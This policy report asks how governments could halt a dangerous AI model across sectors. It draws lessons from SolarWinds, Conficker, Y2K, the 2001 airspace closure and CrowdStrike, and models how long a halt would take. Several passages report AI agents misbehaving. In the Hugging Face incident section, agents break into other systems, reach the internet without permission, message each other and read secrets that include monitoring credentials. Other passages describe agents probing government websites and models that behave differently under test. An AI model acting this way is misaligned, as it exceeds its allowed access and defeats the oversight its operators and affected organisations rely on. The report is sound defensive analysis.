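CISA can also issue *binding operational directives*, which set longer-term requirements for the same agencies. Executive Order 14409 (Federal Register) directed CISA to use them to speed up the defence of federal systems against AI-enabled attacks. In June, a CISA official described one such directive, which would have agencies plan first for the most devastating attacks (DiMolfetta, 2026, *New CISA directive will reshape how agencies prioritize cyber risks, official says*).

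### The SolarWinds response

The SolarWinds hack tested most of these arrangements. Russian intelligence officers hid a back door in updates to Orion, a SolarWinds program for managing computer networks. The company began distributing the updates in March 2020, and up to 18,000 customers installed them.

On 8 December 2020 the security company FireEye announced that hackers had broken into its network. It traced the intrusion to the Orion software and published its findings on 13 December. CISA issued an emergency directive the same day, telling civilian agencies to disconnect or power down affected copies immediately and report by noon on 14 December. Agencies could not reconnect the machines until CISA instructed them to rebuild the systems.

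The FBI, CISA and the intelligence director's office announced a coordination group on 16 December. On 5 January 2021 the group said the hackers were probably Russian. The White House later counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies that the hackers had gone on to exploit. The government formally blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service on 15 April, and four days later it announced the group was standing down.

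CISA ordered agencies to disconnect within hours of FireEye's findings, but most Orion customers were private and not bound by the order. FireEye, Microsoft and the web-address company GoDaddy took over an address that the back door contacted and used it to send a response that made the back door shut itself down. This worked across sectors without an order from any regulator, although it couldn't remove hackers who had already found other ways in.

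The government was much slower to notice the problem. The hackers had been at work for about nine months when FireEye came forward, though it had no general legal duty to report what it found. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, later found that agencies were often slow to share information with one another during the response. An AI provider that discovered a dangerous fault might hesitate longer than FireEye did, because it would be reporting a defect in its own product.

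### What the Conficker volunteers could and couldn't do

The Conficker Working Group was a voluntary coalition that fought a *worm*, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. Conficker infected millions of Windows machines, starting in November 2008. Each infected machine generated a list of 250 web addresses every day and checked them for instructions, so the worm's creators could send commands by registering one of them. Researchers worked out how the worm generated its lists and began registering the addresses first. One researcher, Rick Wesson, paid for some with his own credit card.

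Microsoft announced the coalition in February 2009. It included security companies, researchers and organisations that manage web addresses. The worm's creators responded with a version that would generate 50,000 addresses a day from 1 April, spread across the domains of more than 100 countries. ICANN, which coordinates the world's web addresses, couldn't force most national registries to block the addresses. Volunteers had to persuade the registries, and most agreed.

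The group largely kept the worm's authors from using those addresses, though in April the authors updated the worm on some machines through direct links between infected computers. The volunteers had much less success with the machines' owners, whom they couldn't compel to remove the worm. Microsoft had released a patch for the underlying flaw in October 2008, before Conficker appeared, yet at the end of 2011 it still found the worm on 1.7 million machines. A later report funded by Homeland Security on the lessons of the effort recorded complaints that the government had contributed almost nothing.

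The registries gave up very little by blocking the random-letter domain names that Conficker generated. An AI company that withdrew a popular model would lose revenue and disrupt its customers' work. The response to Conficker is therefore good evidence that competitors will share information and take precautions together when they have little to lose, but weak evidence that they would agree to a halt that seriously hurt their business.

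### Who would lead on AI, and what would count as severe

No directive names a lead agency for an AI emergency. The FBI would be a natural choice if a criminal were misusing a model, and CISA if a faulty model were spreading through hospitals and utilities. If an agent were acting on its own, the FBI might have nobody to arrest, and CISA would need help from the company that built it. The NSA, the Commerce Department and the Treasury also have AI duties. CISA isn't part of the White House's AI task force, and Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reports experts' warnings that leaving it out could make it harder for the group to work with infrastructure operators.

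An AI agent's attack on a government website would easily meet PPD-41's definition of a cyber incident, which covers events that jeopardise the integrity, confidentiality or availability of computers, networks or the information on them. The definition does not require a human attacker. In September OpenAI disclosed that its advanced models may have targeted such sites (DiMolfetta, 2026, *OpenAI says its advanced models may have gone after government websites*).

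Accidental faults are harder to classify. An update that dropped decimal points from bank records would probably count as a cyber incident, because it would corrupt data. A model that gave doctors persuasive but wrong advice might not, since every computer would be working normally. Officials adapting the scale to AI would need a definition that covered harmful outputs as well as damaged systems. They would also have to grade an incident before knowing how many products used the model.

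### Contact lists, and the remedy when there is no patch

AI providers know their direct customers, software vendors know theirs, and CISA and the sector centres know whom to call at large companies. Someone would have to combine their contact lists to find every hospital that depended on a faulty model. PPD-41 generally leaves the affected company to notify others, which protects that company's confidential information. In an AI emergency, that company could be the provider, and customers might lose hours if officials waited for it to warn them.

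CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, published in January 2025, would help with part of the response to a national AI emergency. CISA developed it with AI companies and other agencies through two exercises in 2024. It contains checklists of what to report when someone attacks an AI system or finds a weakness in one, and it explains how CISA will pass the information on. Companies take part voluntarily. The playbook has no procedure for taking a model out of service across several sectors.

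Executive Order 14409 directed the Treasury to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with industry to find software flaws and coordinate patches. The White House launched it on 14 July as Gold Eagle. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reports that Gold Eagle mainly coordinates and doesn't direct companies to fix flaws, and that the administration had not named an agency to run it from day to day. Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) reports that experts called the government's promises overblown but thought the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first.

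A patch usually leaves the program working, so most owners have good reason to install it. A hospital that switches off an AI model, however, loses whatever the model was doing. Unless the provider can restore an earlier version, each hospital needs another model ready or enough staff to do the work by hand. A warning to stop using a model would therefore need to include instructions on what to use instead. The SolarWinds directive required agencies to switch off a product before they had a safe version, but most lost only a network management tool.

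The annex to PPD-41 also contains a rule on restarting systems, which AI laws generally lack. When an incident affects several federal agencies, the agency that owns a system decides when to turn it back on, and the lead agencies must give it a written recommendation. A similar recommendation on AI would give a hospital a better basis for deciding whether to restart a system than its vendor's assurance.

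### RAND's simulated crisis

Somani and colleagues found that governments and companies were poorly prepared for loss of control, even for the first step of detecting it. Detection relies on developers' own tests and monitoring, with few outside checks, and models may behave differently in tests than in use. Ordinary security tools such as firewalls may fail to contain a capable system. The study recommends that developers set escalation procedures and rehearse them regularly, and that governments consider requiring incident reports and protect employees who raise concerns.

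*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), by another RAND team, describes a two-hour exercise that tested how officials might respond. The team ran it four times, beginning in spring 2025. Participants played the senior members of the National Security Council and had to advise the President. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former officials and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The fourth group consisted entirely of officials.

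When the scenario begins, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it. A week into the scenario, participants learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack, have spread worldwide and are taking over factories.

Participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whom they blamed. They favoured preparing for a military confrontation if China was responsible, but wanted China's help in locking down networks if the cause was a rogue AI. They also looked for steps that made sense in either case, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised.

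In all four runs, participants wanted to shut down the riskiest systems but doubted the government could. They didn't know which systems were most vulnerable, how to reach the companies that ran them or what damage a shutdown would cause. They wanted a plan for a targeted shutdown that would avoid catastrophic harm to the public, but thought the country had not done the work needed to write one or carry one out. Two groups also discussed the security and civil rights risks of installing shutdown switches in many products.

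The exercise didn't test any real shutdown, and a scenario about rogue agents was bound to turn the discussion towards stopping them. But if a good plan existed, some of the former deputy secretaries and serving officials who took part would probably have known about it.

### Gruetzemacher's three classes of containment

In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) proposes matching the response to the severity and cause of a loss of control. In *adversarial* cases, where an AI system is deliberately working against people, officials would escalate step by step and keep each measure in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. In *accidental* cases, where systems interact too fast or depend on one another too closely for people to keep up, the proposal calls for automatic circuit breakers like those on stock exchanges.

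| Class | Scale of the measures | Adversarial case | Accidental case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No more than one facility | Closer monitoring; isolating the system | Automatic kill switches; human checkpoints |
| 1 | Serious restrictions on data centres, networks or robots | Cutting networks; denying the system computing power | Emergency shutdown orders from regulators; limits on computing |
| 2 | Widespread shutdown of critical infrastructure | Cutting power and industrial production | Coordinated shutdowns in several countries |

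Officials would reserve class 2 for the most extreme threats, because it could harm billions of people by cutting off medical care, food and water. Gruetzemacher also distinguishes containing a system from neutralising it. If officials restore the network while a hidden copy survives, the emergency may begin again. CISA took a similar precaution when it kept agencies from reconnecting Orion until they had rebuilt the machines.

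Unlike the cyber severity scale, the scheme links the size of an emergency to what officials should switch off. But it defines each class by the measures the incident justifies, so officials would still need another way to decide whether an incident had reached class 1. Gruetzemacher also leaves detection and verification out of the framework, so it wouldn't help officials tell an accident from an adversary's actions.

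Gruetzemacher thinks circuit breakers are politically easy enough to build now. That seems right for a switch inside one company, but a national version depends on regulators being able to order AI systems shut down across sectors, and American regulators don't have that power. The proposal that a system should be disconnected if its circuit breaker fails also suits a trading program much better than a dose calculator in use during a hospital shift.

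### Crisis plans in the EU and China

The EU also coordinates separate authorities, but gives them more power over companies. Its NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity requires every member state to name an authority to manage large-scale cyber crises. These authorities work together in a network called EU-CyCLONe, while national technical teams share details of attacks through a second network. A plan that EU governments adopted in June 2025 connects both networks to political leaders.

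Neither network can order a company to stop anything, but national authorities can. NIS2 requires member states to give these authorities the power to issue binding instructions to essential companies, including large cloud providers, to prevent or remedy an incident. They could probably order a cloud company to disconnect an AI agent that was attacking hospitals. As in the United States, a model that was merely inaccurate might not count as a security incident. Companies must send an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, two days sooner than the planned American deadline. Many member states were late in putting these rules into national law.

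China's system is more centralised. Its 2017 plan for cybersecurity incidents has four levels of severity and puts a national headquarters in charge of the worst. Since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have had to report serious incidents within about an hour. The Cybersecurity Law also lets officials restrict communications in a particular area during a major security emergency, with approval from the State Council, China's cabinet. Before the law existed, officials had already cut off most internet access in Xinjiang for about ten months from July 2009.

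China could therefore probably isolate a region faster than the United States. But the AI system might keep running on machines in that region, and the plan's four levels would only help officials decide who should take charge.

### When coordination is enough

The main objection to using the American arrangement for AI is that it rarely compels anyone outside the government. A coordination group could agree within an hour that a model was dangerous and still have to ask the provider to withdraw it. If the provider refused, the group would need a member with the legal power to force the withdrawal, and sector agencies' powers seldom apply to model providers.

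Supporters of the arrangement can answer that companies have often cooperated without an order. Microsoft, FireEye and GoDaddy disabled the SolarWinds back door, and web-address registries in dozens of countries helped contain Conficker. Companies also know their own systems better than officials do, and a voluntary request avoids a legal dispute over the government's power to act.

In those cases, though, the companies were fighting someone else's malicious software. Anthropic withdrew its own models in June only after receiving a written order, and OpenAI, having seen this, then delayed GPT-5.6 without one. Both decisions suggest voluntary coordination works better when companies know an order could follow.

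The government combined several agencies' powers in 2021 to respond to a hack of Microsoft's Exchange email software. Microsoft released patches on 2 March, and CISA ordered civilian agencies to act the next day. The government also formed a coordination group that included private companies. Many owners patched their servers, but some failed to remove backdoors that hackers had already installed. The FBI then obtained a court warrant and deleted the backdoors from hundreds of privately owned computers, in most cases before telling the owners. A similar coordination group for AI could prepare court applications and draft export-control letters in advance, without waiting for Congress to consider proposals to give Homeland Security its own shutdown power.

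## What the Year 2000 repair effort shows about coordination across sectors

Eighteen years before PPD-41, federal officials faced a software defect that affected every sector and would start causing serious trouble on a known date, 1 January 2000. They couldn't order most owners to repair their systems, but the owners largely did so anyway.

### A defect that nobody owned

Programmers in the 1950s and 1960s saved scarce memory by recording years with two digits, so 1966 became 66. Later programmers kept the practice. By the 1990s, banks, utilities, airlines and government agencies all depended on software that might read 00 as 1900 and miscalculate a pension, reject a valid order or stop. In 1996, a computer blocked delivery of a batch of tinned corned beef with a use-by date of 00 because it calculated that the tins were 96 years out of date, according to the UK Government's *Modernising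 Government in Action* (2000).

Some of the chips that control machinery had the same flaw. *Utilities and the National Power Grid* (1998), a hearing of the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, records Senator Robert Bennett's description of a test at an American power station. When staff moved the clock forward to 1 January 2000, a safety system wrongly detected danger and shut the generator down. They tried again three days later, and a different part failed. An oil company that checked one refinery found date-dependent chips in 12 systems. Four failed the test, and any one of them could have stopped the plant.

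The Year 2000 problem, or Y2K, threatened a common-mode failure. The systems at risk shared a programming habit rather than a supplier, so no company could correct the mistake for everyone, and no regulator had authority over all the owners. The Social Security Administration alone had more than 50 million lines of code to check. Two organisations could also repair their computers properly and still have trouble exchanging data if they had chosen incompatible date formats.

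### Koskinen's council

President Clinton signed Executive Order 13073, the White House's *Year 2000 Conversion* (1998), on 4 February 1998. It required the heads of federal agencies to give the problem their highest priority and prevent disruption to critical programmes. The order had much less force outside government, where it told agencies to "cooperate" with the private companies that ran banks, power stations and telephone networks.

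The order also created the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, with a member from each department. Its chair, the former budget official John Koskinen, held the rank of assistant to the President. In Government Executive's *The Response to the Y2K Challenge Offers Lessons for the Pandemic* (2020), Koskinen recalls that he also invited the independent regulators, including the Federal Reserve and the SEC, and that they all joined, although they usually want to be free of White House initiatives. He asked each agency to send someone who could make decisions on the spot, because there was no time to check with headquarters.

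The members spent an afternoon listing the parts of the economy where computer failures would seriously harm the country, and came up with 25, including water treatment and chemical companies. Federal agencies then led a working group for each area, together with its trade associations. The groups eventually had more than 250 partner organisations, according to *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000), a review by the Government Accountability Office. Many of the associations had only ever lobbied and written policy papers, and Koskinen had to convince them that officials had come to help rather than give orders.

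Banks and telephone companies said their lawyers wouldn't let them share what they knew about Year 2000 problems. Sharing information with competitors might break antitrust law, and a company that mistakenly called a product safe might be sued. In October 1998, Congress passed the Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act, which gave limited protection to companies that shared information in good faith. GAO reported that the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion had concluded that the Act led to more disclosure. Several large telephone companies offered to tell smaller ones what they had learned, and electricity companies held regional conferences on faulty chips and how to test for them.

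### Orders for some, persuasion for the rest

The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem concluded in *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) that there had been too little time for top-down regulation, except in industries already highly regulated. Finance was one of these, and the SEC took action against stockbrokers who failed to report on their readiness. Small chemical producers had no comparable regulator.

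| Who | What they had to do | What they did voluntarily |
|---|---|---|
| Federal agencies | Repair critical systems and report their progress every quarter | Share methods and test results |
| Stockbrokers | Report their readiness to the SEC | Work with the Council through their trade association |
| Nuclear power plants | Report their readiness to their regulator by 1 July 1999 | Aim for the industry's target of June 1999 |
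| Other electric utilities | Keep the emergency plans their regulators already required | Answer NERC's surveys and take part in drills |
| State governments | Nothing under the President's order | Appoint coordinators and join monthly calls |

Koskinen often relied on embarrassment. He invited every state to send its Y2K coordinator to a meeting with the governors' association, expecting any state without a coordinator to appoint one quickly. The Council also encouraged trade associations to name the companies that had answered their surveys, and GAO records that participation rose as some associations did.

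Electricity is the clearest example of a sector organising itself. NERC now sets mandatory standards, but in 1998 it was a voluntary body in an industry with about 3,200 utilities. That June, Bennett's staff surveyed ten large electricity, oil and gas companies. Only two had finished assessing their automated systems, and none had a complete contingency plan for Y2K.

The Energy Department asked NERC to assess the whole industry, and about 98% of electricity supply and delivery organisations took part. In November 1998, they were on average 44% of the way through repairs and testing, and almost half expected to miss the June target, according to GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (1999). By August 1999, NERC was reporting that more than 99% of systems were repaired and tested, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Power Systems Ready for Y2K*. The utilities supplied these figures themselves,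 and GAO did not check the November ones.

### The centre that watched the clocks change

Clinton set up an Information Coordination Center in June 1999 through *Executive Order 13127*, sixteen months after creating the Council. The center worked around the clock from 30 December to 3 January, according to Nextgov's *President's Y2K council disbands* (2000). Between 175 and 200 people collected reports from government and industry and rated each sector green, yellow or red. Emergency managers in all 50 states were on duty at the same time.

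The Senate committee noted that the centre was expressly not a decision-making body. Senior officials from many agencies were in the building, so they could have agreed on a response quickly if a serious failure had begun to spread. But each would have had to act under their own agency's powers.

### Britain's Action 2000

The British government founded a company, Action 2000, in September 1997 to coordinate the work. It gave the company £58 million but kept it at a distance so that businesses would see it as independent. Action 2000 had no formal powers over businesses, but its chairman, Don Cruickshank, had direct access to ministers, much as Koskinen had the backing of the President.

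The government also hired consultants to map how essential services depended on one another. They identified 58 main processes and more than 1,000 subsidiary ones, which the UK Government describes as the first full analysis of its kind. Action 2000 then brought the providers together in a National Infrastructure Forum and divided them into 25 sectors. A regulator or other responsible body arranged an independent assessment of each sector, and Action 2000 published the results as coloured ratings. All water companies, for example, were rated amber in October 1998 and blue, the best rating, by June 1999. Action 2000 warned providers that it would publicly name any that fell behind.

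These ratings are better evidence of readiness than the American surveys, because outside engineers visited sites and watched tests. The system still depended on cooperation, and it worked partly because, as officials later observed, nobody wanted to be the only one behind in their sector.

### What it cost and what failed

The Commerce Department estimated that American governments and businesses spent about $100 billion on Y2K, including roughly $8.5 billion by the federal government. The consultancy Gartner put the American total at $150 billion to $225 billion. Worldwide estimates ranged from $320 billion to $500 billion, but the Senate committee cautioned that organisations had not agreed on how to count the spending. Britain's central government spent about £380 million, and England's health service about £350 million.

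The change to 2000 caused little disruption. The most serious American failure affected a military intelligence satellite system, whose ground station could not process information. The Pentagon switched to backup procedures and restored full service on 3 January. Warning systems for dangerous winds failed at eight sites for about two hours, which could have mattered in bad weather. Seven nuclear plants had minor faults in equipment unrelated to safety. By mid-February, Medicare's contractors had received at least 50,475 claims dated 1900 or 2099.

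Some repairs caused new failures. In Florida, Manatee County's Y2K repairs led to incorrect utility bills, and 20,000 customers received the corrected ones a month late. The number of failures is unknown, because companies had no reason to publicise faults they could fix quietly. Thirty-two countries officially reported no incidents, although reliable news services had reported incidents in many of them.

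### Whether the effort was necessary

On New Year's Day 2000, people were already suggesting that the repair effort had been an overreaction. The best evidence for that view is that no country suffered a major breakdown, even though most analysts agreed that the United States had spent more per person than Italy, Spain or Russia. Experts had also overestimated the danger from embedded chips. In late 1998 and early 1999 they expected 2% to 3% of these chips to fail, but tests in late 1999 put the figure at 0.001%.

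Defenders reply that engineers found and fixed real defects, as at the refinery. Britain's Ministry of Defence identified more than 30,000 vulnerable systems, about 1,700 of them critical, and reported that 35% needed fixing. Defenders also offer several reasons why countries that spent little avoided major failures. Those countries had fewer computers and less interconnected systems. Many used the same commercial software as other countries, so they could install corrections that others had paid to develop. Late starters could also use American diagnostic tools and learn from earlier mistakes, partly through a UN-sponsored cooperation centre. Multinational companies repaired the systems in their own foreign offices. Some organisations turned their clocks back, which postponed the problem, and others switched to manual operation or kept extra staff on duty that night.

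The Senate committee judged the spending necessary. Koskinen says that nobody he knows who worked on the problem in a bank, power plant or telephone company thinks the money was wasted. But both the committee and Koskinen had spent about two years urging people to act, so neither was neutral.

The failures themselves offer better evidence, because several happened in software that hadn't been repaired. Shops that hadn't installed a free upgrade to their payment software charged customers twice, and officials traced most of the misdated Medicare claims to providers that hadn't upgraded. The defect was therefore real. But these were billing errors that people could correct afterwards, and they don't show what would have happened if the largest banks or Social Security had left their main systems unrepaired.

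Repairing the main financial and government software was probably worth the money. It is much less clear that the country needed to spend $100 billion, and later tests suggest that some of the work on embedded chips was unnecessary.

### How an AI emergency would differ

Koskinen had almost 23 months before the deadline, and some agencies had started years earlier. The share of critical systems ready at major federal agencies rose from 21% in May 1997 to 99.9% by December 1999. The fixed deadline gave executives an obvious reason to pay attention, whereas an AI emergency would come without a date. In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew Fable about a day after Amazon called officials, less time than the Council needed to organise a meeting of state coordinators.

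Engineers also knew what was wrong and could test for it by setting a computer's clock forward to see whether it failed. There is no similar test for an unidentified fault in a language model. Once someone noticed that an update dropped decimal points, each vendor could check its own product for the error, and the task would become more like Y2K repair. In a suspected loss of control, however, a model might behave well in tests and badly in use.

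Officials had trouble judging the danger even though they knew the date and the defect. In February 1999 the Senate committee wrote that it could not predict what would happen on 1 January because the data did not exist. Officials facing an unfamiliar AI fault would probably know less, and they would have to decide sooner.

Repair also suited the owners much better than a halt would. A bank that corrected its dates kept all its business and often ended up with newer computers. Like the response to Conficker, the Y2K repair effort is therefore weak evidence that companies would cooperate in a halt that hurt their business.

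Persuasion also took time. Koskinen needed months to recruit trade associations, get a bill through Congress and set up quarterly progress reports. The Senate committee thought new regulation would have been too slow for a deadline two years away. If an emergency left only two hours to respond, the working groups would be too slow, and an official who already had the power to issue orders could act sooner. Congress would have to grant any new power well before the emergency.

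Finally, the date bug couldn't react to the repair effort, so Koskinen could hold press conferences and publish each industry's progress without making the problem worse. He thought candour helped, since the public was more likely to believe an industry that admitted it was only 40% finished. An AI agent evading control, or criminals using one, might read such a report. Officials might then have to keep quiet about which hospitals and utilities hadn't yet disconnected the agent, and lose some of the public confidence that openness built in 1999.

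Y2K is a reasonable model for handling a faulty update once someone has found the fault, especially if owners can keep working while they fix it, but a poor one for stopping an AI agent that is still acting.

### What officials could reuse

Before Y2K, no federal agency had a complete inventory of its information technology, according to Koskinen, and the Defense Department did not know how many critical systems it had. Agencies had to make these lists before they could start repairs. A similar list for AI would record which products depend on which models and whom to call at each vendor. Officials could begin with the largest hospitals, banks and utilities. They could use the British map of 58 processes as a guide to tracing effects from one sector to another.

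Such a list would need constant updating. The Senate committee found that most readiness information was out of date as soon as it was published, and an AI vendor can change the model behind its product overnight.

The 1998 Disclosure Act is also worth copying. The present law on sharing cyber threats was written for attacks, so it may not cover an accidental defect in a model. A new law could protect a provider that warned its competitors and customers about a suspected fault before confirming it. Like the 1998 Act, it should cover only statements made in good faith, or companies could use it to avoid liability for misleading customers.

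Another weakness is that regulators in different sectors don't have to tell one another what they find. A convenor with the President's backing could address this. Koskinen brought independent regulators together without any new power over them. A similar convenor could put an FDA investigator in touch with the SEC within minutes and ask each agency to use whatever powers it had. But if the model provider refused to cooperate, the convenor, like a cyber coordination group, would still depend on the agencies' powers.

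The post would also have to be permanent. The President's Council closed soon after the leap day of February 2000, which made sense for a problem with an end date. But an AI emergency could come at any time, and sixteen months would be far too long to wait for a coordination centre.

Contingency plans are the part of the Y2K effort most relevant to halting AI, because they covered how to work without the computer. On the Navajo Nation, seven of the police force's eight computer-aided dispatch servers failed, and staff used a manual process until 19 January. A tissue-processing machine at a veterans' hospital would not run automatically in 2000, but staff could still operate it by hand. Similarly, a hospital that had kept paper procedures for scheduling operations could turn off a faulty AI agent with less risk to patients.

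Many of the organisations that coped in January 2000 had extra staff on duty because they knew the date in advance, and some of those staff had done the work by hand before computers arrived. A hospital told without warning to stop using its AI tools would have only that day's staff, so it would need to rehearse its manual procedures regularly.

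## How long a halt across sectors would take

Engineers had months to repair the date bug, but a faulty AI model could start harming patients and bank customers within hours. Suppose the fault is the overnight update that drops decimal points. Someone has to detect that the answers are wrong, trace the errors in several products to one model, and decide to halt it. The order then has to reach every owner (anyone who controls a running copy of the model or a product built on it). Each owner has to carry it out, and someone has to verify that the system has stopped.

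The first three stages mostly happen one after another, so their times add up. After that, owners can act at the same time, but the halt isn't complete until the slowest of them has finished:

total time = detecting + tracing + deciding + the slowest owner's time (reaching, executing and verifying)

In practice the stages can overlap. Officials may order a precautionary halt before they know the cause, as China did the day after the second 737 MAX crash, and some owners will switch a system off without waiting for an order. But the formula is still a fair guide to where extra speed would help. Deciding an hour sooner completes the halt an hour sooner, while speeding up the typical owner may make no difference if the slowest owner stays slow.

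### Detecting and tracing the Hugging Face intrusion

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, both companies published dated accounts that together give an unusually detailed record of detection and tracing. The agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July, after about two and a half days, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the break-in to an autonomous system of AI agents, but the company didn't yet know whose they were.

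OpenAI had earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent leaving messages for other agents and reaching the internet without permission, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On 27 June, two weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face, a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the company's internal research network. Staff traced the scanning to a cybersecurity test, but OpenAI misjudged how serious it was, and the on-call team advised that the test didn't have to stop.

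After another alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI took five and a half hours to start shutting down the test responsible. In that time the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool, according to OpenAI's technical report. The next day, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had kept on an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials. Hugging Face had also found one of OpenAI's internal addresses in its own investigation. The two companies identified the source by comparing their records.

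OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents seven days after Hugging Face cut them off. Perez puts the delay at four days, which fits the time since Hugging Face's public announcement but not since the intrusion ended. The amount of evidence probably slowed the investigation. The agents took about 17,600 actions, most of which failed, according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) describes how the company used GLM 5.2, an openly available AI model, to help sort through them.

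Other incidents took longer to come to light. In June an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on an Australian government website for Medicare statistics, but the authorities did not hear about it until September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). An incident can also remain only partly traced. Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried to hack into a US Education Department website, but OpenAI had not confirmed this by late September, according to Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026).

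All these agents accessed other organisations' computers, which tends to leave records that investigators can follow. A model that drops decimal points leaves only wrong numbers in the files of hospitals and banks that have no reason to compare records. Someone might notice a tenfold overdose within the hour, while a small error in credit scores could go unnoticed for months.

### Deciding to stop

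OpenAI has since tried to limit how long its staff can spend deciding. Fortune (2026) reports that new monitoring tools should alert safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the teams can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must pause the training run or evaluation immediately. Pausing is now the default, so the system no longer stays on when staff can't agree. OpenAI will probably pause some harmless runs as a result. That is tolerable for a research test, but a regulator could hardly halt a hospital's AI system after every unexplained alert.

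Government decisions have taken from about an hour to several days. On 11 September 2001, air traffic controllers in Boston concluded at about 8:25 a.m. that hijackers had taken over an airliner. At about 9:45, Ben Sliney, the FAA's national operations manager, ordered every aircraft in American airspace to land. By then three hijacked airliners had hit buildings, so the emergency was obvious. The FAA took three days to ground the 737 MAX in 2019, when the evidence was less clear. In June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a written order about a day after Amazon's warning.

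### An illustration with 1,000 deployers

Once officials have decided on a halt, they have to reach the owners. The following numbers are invented to show how the delay works and are not estimates of how fast real hospitals or banks would respond.

Suppose 1,000 deployers have to stop using a model. Each takes an average of two hours to stop after officials issue the order, and no deployer's delay affects another's. The delays follow an *exponential distribution*, so a deployer still running the model is just as likely to stop in the next hour whether it has already taken one hour or ten. After *t* hours, the expected share of deployers still running the model is e^(−t/2).

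Half the deployers have stopped after about 1.4 hours and 99% after about 9.2 hours, but the last one takes about 15 hours on average. With 1,000 deployers running, the average wait until one stops is 2/1,000 of an hour. The next wait averages 2/999 of an hour, and so on until the last deployer, which takes another two hours on average. These waits add up to 2 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000), or about 15 hours. The last deployer has a 90% chance of stopping between about 12 and 20 hours after the order.

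The number of deployers affects the time to a full halt less than their average delay does. With 10,000 deployers instead of 1,000, the last would stop after about 20 hours on average, five hours later. Doubling each deployer's average delay to four hours would raise the average for the last of the 1,000 to 30 hours.

Out-of-date contacts matter more. If 3% of the entries on the contact list are wrong, about 30 deployers never receive the order and the halt is never completed. Suppose officials find the right person at each of these deployers after an extra delay that is also exponentially distributed, with an average of 24 hours. The last deployer would then stop after about four days. Most deployers would still have stopped within two hours, so an official looking only at the early figures might think the halt was nearly complete.

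### When delays are linked

Real deployers' delays are unlikely to be independent. Many hospitals buy from the same few software vendors, and a hospital may need its vendor's help to switch a tool off safely. Suppose half the 1,000 deployers depend on a vendor that can't help them until 12 hours after the order. Only about half would have stopped within nine hours, compared with 99% without the vendor delay, and the last would take almost 26 hours on average.

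| Assumption | Half have stopped | 99% have stopped | The last one stops, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent delays averaging 2 hours | 1.4 hours | 9.2 hours | 15 hours |
| The same, but 30 contacts are out of date and take an extra day on average to correct | 1.4 hours | 28 hours | 98 hours |
| The same as the first row, but half the deployers first wait 12 hours for one vendor | 12 hours | 20 hours | 26 hours |

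Linked delays can make a full halt faster. If all 1,000 deployers wait for a single approval, which takes two hours on average, and stop the moment it arrives, the last deployer stops after two hours on average, instead of the 15 it would take with independent delays. But if the approval is late, they all keep running until it arrives. With exponential delays, there is about a 14% chance that all 1,000 are still running after four hours. If their delays were independent, about 135 would still be running at that point, and it would be practically impossible for all of them to be.

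Much the same is true when a provider cuts off its own service. If all 1,000 deployers send their requests to its servers, it can stop them all without contacting any of them, and the halt takes no longer for ten thousand customers than for ten. The disadvantage is that the halt depends on one company. If the provider refuses or its shutdown system fails, officials have to contact the deployers individually.

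### Clearing American airspace in 2001

About 4,500 aircraft were flying when Sliney gave the order to land. By about 12:15 p.m., two and a half hours later, American airspace was clear of commercial and private flights. Officials had reached thousands of separate operators in that time, and the slowest complied much sooner than the last deployer in the illustration.

Controllers were already in radio contact with most of the pilots, so they didn't have to look anyone up. They could verify compliance by watching each aircraft descend on radar. Landing was routine for pilots, who only had to do it a little earlier than planned. No pilot could delay landing for longer than the fuel lasted, whereas in the illustration a deployer's delay has no upper limit. Canada took in more than 200 flights bound for the United States, which would otherwise have had nowhere suitable to land.

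The hijackers of United Airlines Flight 93, who were still in the air, ignored the order, and the plane crashed in Pennsylvania at 10:03 after passengers fought back. The airspace closure is therefore strong evidence that thousands of willing operators can stop quickly if an authority is already in contact with them, but it doesn't show how fast anyone could stop an operator, or an AI agent, that refuses.

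### CrowdStrike's faulty update

At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike began sending out a faulty file for its Windows security software. Computers that were online downloaded it automatically, often within minutes, and crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that it had affected about 8.5 million computers by then.

Withdrawing the file protected computers that hadn't yet downloaded it but did little for those that had. Many could no longer start normally, so CrowdStrike couldn't repair them over the internet. Someone had to start each one in a recovery mode and delete the file, sometimes after finding an encryption key. On 25 July, six days after the update, CrowdStrike's chief executive said that more than 97% of the company's Windows installations were back online, and on 29 July the company reported about 99%.

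These owners badly wanted the repair because their computers were useless without it. A hospital told to switch off an AI tool that seemed to be working might act more slowly, but turning off a program is usually easier than repairing a computer that won't start.

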